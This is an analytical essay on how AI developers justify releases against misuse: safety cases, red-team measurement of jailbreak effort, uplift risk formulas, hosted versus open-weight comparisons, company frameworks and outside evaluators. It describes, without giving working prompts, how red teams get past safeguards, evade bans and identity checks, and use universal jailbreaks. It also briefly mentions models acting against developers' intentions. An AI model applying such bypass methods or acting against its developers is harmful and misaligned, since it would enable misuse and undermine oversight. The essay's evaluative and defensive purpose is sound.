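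The AI Office needs staff to check compliance. The chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The workload could also grow far beyond the drafters' plans. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. The chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

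Another objection is that the duties apply to models, while much of the danger depends on what people connect them to. The chapter partly addresses this, since signatories agree to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Their tests must also match the tools the model is likely to have in use.

A developer can't foresee every product, though, and may never see how a customer has set one up. According to Mondaq, businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if they think its developer has broken the Act. The AI Office can learn about real products from these complaints, but a business whose own careless setup caused the problem has little reason to complain.

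## From test results to a release decision

An expert needed more than seven hours to break one of the systems AISI tested. Somebody has to decide whether that is enough for release, and the EU's Code of Practice sets no figure. A safety case is one way to justify the decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, takes its definition of the term from a British defence standard: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

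The paper describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to need special safeguards. OpenAI relied largely on this kind of argument when it decided to publish gpt-oss. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards keep attackers from using them.

### A safety case for a hosted assistant

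*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out the second kind of case for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold T, which might be a number of deaths per year. A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

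The argument has three main claims:

- The model can push the risk above T only by helping novices along one known route.
- The safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

Each claim depends on smaller ones that a reviewer can check, such as that the red team's requests resemble those of real attackers. A reviewer who rejects a smaller claim can see which larger claims lose support.

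The evidence starts with a red team. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get the model to answer as many as possible. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of answers against hours worked, with partial credit for less helpful answers. The resulting curve is more informative than the time to the first jailbreak.

The developer tests bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks with a new account. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

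### From hours of effort to risk

The developer next has to estimate how many attackers would put in that much effort. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the assistant adds. If novices make a attempts per year and each success causes damage D, the annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the added risk.

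Safeguards affect the result by slowing attackers down:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes Q requests per day needs r/Q days to make r requests. E(r) is the extra time spent getting those requests past the safeguards. Under this equation, the attacker reaches the same chance of success but takes longer.

Safeguards can still prevent misuse even though AISI has broken every system it has tested. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and an attacker can use five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the project takes 80. If the time attackers persist before giving up follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, about 51% would last for 20 days (e^(−20/30)), but only about 7% would last for 80. The safeguards would therefore prevent about 86% of the projects that attackers would otherwise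 have finished, even though anyone who persists for the full 80 days gets all 100 answers.

But the result depends heavily on how long attackers keep trying, which no red team can measure. If they keep trying for 120 days on average, the same safeguards prevent only about 39% of the projects.

### When a safeguard fails after release

A safeguard can weaken after release because many more people are trying to break it. In the example, the red team keeps working, searches the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

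Clymer and colleagues checked this one-month deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. The risk rose gradually, because novices still needed time to finish their projects, and crossed the threshold after three months. The deadline was therefore short enough in that simulation, but it is arbitrary and the simulation uses example settings.

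The method doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days. It may suit a slow biological project much better than a cyberattack that needs only one working exploit. It also covers only models behind an API, where the developer can still restrict access.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions two other ways to argue that a release is safe. The developer can show that the model's abilities pose no unacceptable risk even without safeguards, or help society withstand misuse, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. Developers of open-weight models would have to rely mainly on these arguments.

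### AISI's five steps

The safety case builds on a general procedure in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally including which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful behaviour, some keep attackers out, and some maintain the others over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
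4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

The order is useful because a developer that states its requirement before testing can't quietly lower it to match the result. AISI also sees value in showing the justification to outsiders and publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary. But neither the steps nor the Code includes a pass mark.

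### The same model, hosted and downloadable

A much simpler estimate shows how the form of release can change the decision:

added harm = N × q × Δ × H

N is the number of people who try to misuse the model, and q is the share who get past the safeguards and are not stopped later. Δ is the capability gain, measured here as the increase in each attacker's chance of success compared with using other available tools. H is the harm from one success. All numbers in this table are invented.

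| | Hosted model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| People who try (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who get the model to help | 20 (2% bypass the safeguards) | 600 (60% can run it without safeguards) |
| People the developer stops later | 10 | 0 |
| Effective attackers (N × q) | 10 | 600 |
| Added harm if Δ is 0.1 percentage points and H is $100 million | $1 million | $60 million |
| Added harm if Δ is zero | $0 | $0 |

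If the developer's limit were $10 million, it could host this model but not publish the weights. If Δ were a tenth as large, the figure for public weights would be $6 million and both releases would fall within the limit. If Δ were zero, the 60-fold difference would disappear, because removing the safeguards would give attackers nothing they didn't already have.

Most of the inputs are guesses. Red-teaming gives some evidence for the 2%, and controlled studies or comparisons with other models give some for Δ. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers there are, and a developer can't easily know what share of successful attackers its monitoring misses. The 60% depends on hardware, skill and how easy other people have made the model to use. H could vary enormously from one attack to the next.

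If N, Δ and H each have a 95% confidence interval running from one-tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate, and their errors are independent and lognormal, the 95% interval for their product extends by a factor of about 54 in either direction (10^√3). The $1 million estimate for the hosted model would then have a range of about $19,000 to $54 million, which is far too wide to show that the risk is below $10 million.

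The comparison between the two releases is more reliable. Errors in N, Δ and H affect both columns equally, so the ratio depends only on the two values of q. This assumes that both releases attract the same attackers and give them the same help. Identity checks may scare some attackers away from the hosted model, and disguising an answer to get it past a classifier can make the answer less accurate, both of which would widen the gap.

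The value of q can also change suddenly. If a universal jailbreak raised it from 1% to 30% for one month before the developer fixed it, the average for the year would be about 3.4%, more than three times the original estimate. If the fix took three months, the average would be about 8.3%. An estimate for a hosted model therefore needs assumptions about both how often the safeguards fail and how quickly the developer responds.

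### OpenAI's frameworks

The largest developers have published frameworks that connect a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI can't deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk.

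OpenAI staff compile a Safeguards Report that describes the ways harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and the risk that remains. A group of company leaders can then recommend release, request more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

The framework offers three arguments that malicious users won't cause severe harm: they can't get past the safeguards, monitoring will catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these works well once the weights are public. Releasing weights can trigger a new assessment, and the framework gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test the model beforehand. In practice, it would be hard to justify publishing the weights of a model at the High level except by arguing that other available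 models already pose much the same risk.

One clause allows OpenAI to reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

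This is consistent with the estimate, in which a rival's release reduces Δ. But being more protective than the rival is a low standard if the rival's safeguards are as easy to bypass as Grok 4.5's. If several developers adopted similar clauses, each could cite the others' reductions to justify its own. The condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

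OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers its legal duties in California and the EU, sets a lower threshold for severe risk, which includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, and considers the release and distribution strategy when it chooses safeguards. It also records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgment.

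In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a critic of the main AI companies' safety practices, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework does require an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but leaves the numbers to later reports.

The gap was larger at the Critical level, for which OpenAI had not specified safeguards in 2025. The company committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*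 confirmed that it had. The company was therefore revising its rules at about the same time as it was applying them to a finished model.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability. It changed the policy substantially in February 2026 and later clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

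The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It provides for regular Risk Reports and outside review of them, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, looks much like a safety case. Its section on misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) sets out numbered claims, including that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, and lists the argument's limitations. The section also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

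Google DeepMind and Meta define dangerous cyber abilities in different ways, as Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) shows. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Meta names three outcomes:

- an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network;
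- automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them;
- widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

Testers can check the first of Meta's outcomes fairly directly on a simulated network. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, they also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage those attackers would do, which are among the least certain inputs to any risk estimate. But Google DeepMind's threshold covers attacks that nobody thought to list.

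The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies' thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "material", so developers still have to use their own judgment. The frameworks also focus on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for use by highly skilled, well-funded groups.

### What red teams can miss

A safety case fails if the red team is less capable or less patient than the real attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teamers who are more competent than novices on average, have at least as many resources as novices do, and earn large sums for successful attacks. The red-teamers shouldn't own shares in the company, because they would then profit from finding no vulnerabilities.

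Even a very good red team is small, so it can miss a jailbreak that outsiders later find. If each of 50 red-teamers has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there is about a 61% chance that none of them will (0.99^50). If 10,000 outsiders then try, each with only a tenth of that chance, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and only one has to publish the technique for others to use it.

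Automation may help. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a system that would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It set this goal because it may one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests can simulate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. This is good progress, but it doesn't show that the system can match a state's specialists.

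Tests can also miss harm that develops over a conversation. According to a November 2026 Anthropic paper described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

### No track record

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because fires are common, but catastrophic misuse is so rare that a clean record provides very little evidence about its risk. By the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, only that the average rate is below about one per year. By the same rule, showing that the rate is below one per century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, with the same model, attackers and safeguards throughout.

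OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. The post mostly concerns models that misbehave during training, but the same problem affects misuse, because a new model may make possible a kind of attack for which earlier tests provide no evidence.

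Developers can respond by choosing pessimistic values, but the errors multiply. If each of the four inputs to the simple estimate is three times too high, the result is 81 times too high (3^4), and the developer may withhold a useful model for no good reason. Clymer and colleagues warn about this danger and describe their own model as a toy with highly uncertain settings, but they still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. I agree, as long as the developer publishes the range and not just its most convenient number.

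### Who checks the developer's case

A developer that profits from a release has a reason to choose optimistic values, and it can do so without lying. If it halves each of the four inputs, and each new value is still defensible, the estimate falls by a factor of 16. Outside assessors can question those choices only if they can see the evidence.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the independent evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. GovAI argues that such embedded assessments are useful for risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. For example, they can help test bans and misuse monitoring, because outsiders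 can't otherwise see how many attackers these measures miss.

The first assessments, however, mostly concern models that act against their developers' intentions, so they will provide little evidence about hostile users. OpenAI also chose the evaluators. Access alone doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a release, and one that depends on a developer for future access may hesitate to criticise it.

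Common reporting rules would make developers' cases easier to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, recommends that developers publish how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards, how capable the model is after a bypass, and how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Developers would report these results for each major form of access instead of once per model. A single result for the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would hide the difference between public and vetted access.

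The report also sketches combined "safeguard levels", which would rate a release's protection against different kinds of attacker. A regulator could use these levels more easily than a long list of results, but a combined score can hide one badly protected area. Current tests mostly cover the model's own safeguards, so the ratings would need new evidence about access checks and monitoring. Independent assessors would have less reason than the developer to choose a convenient value for N or H, but they would still have to guess those values.
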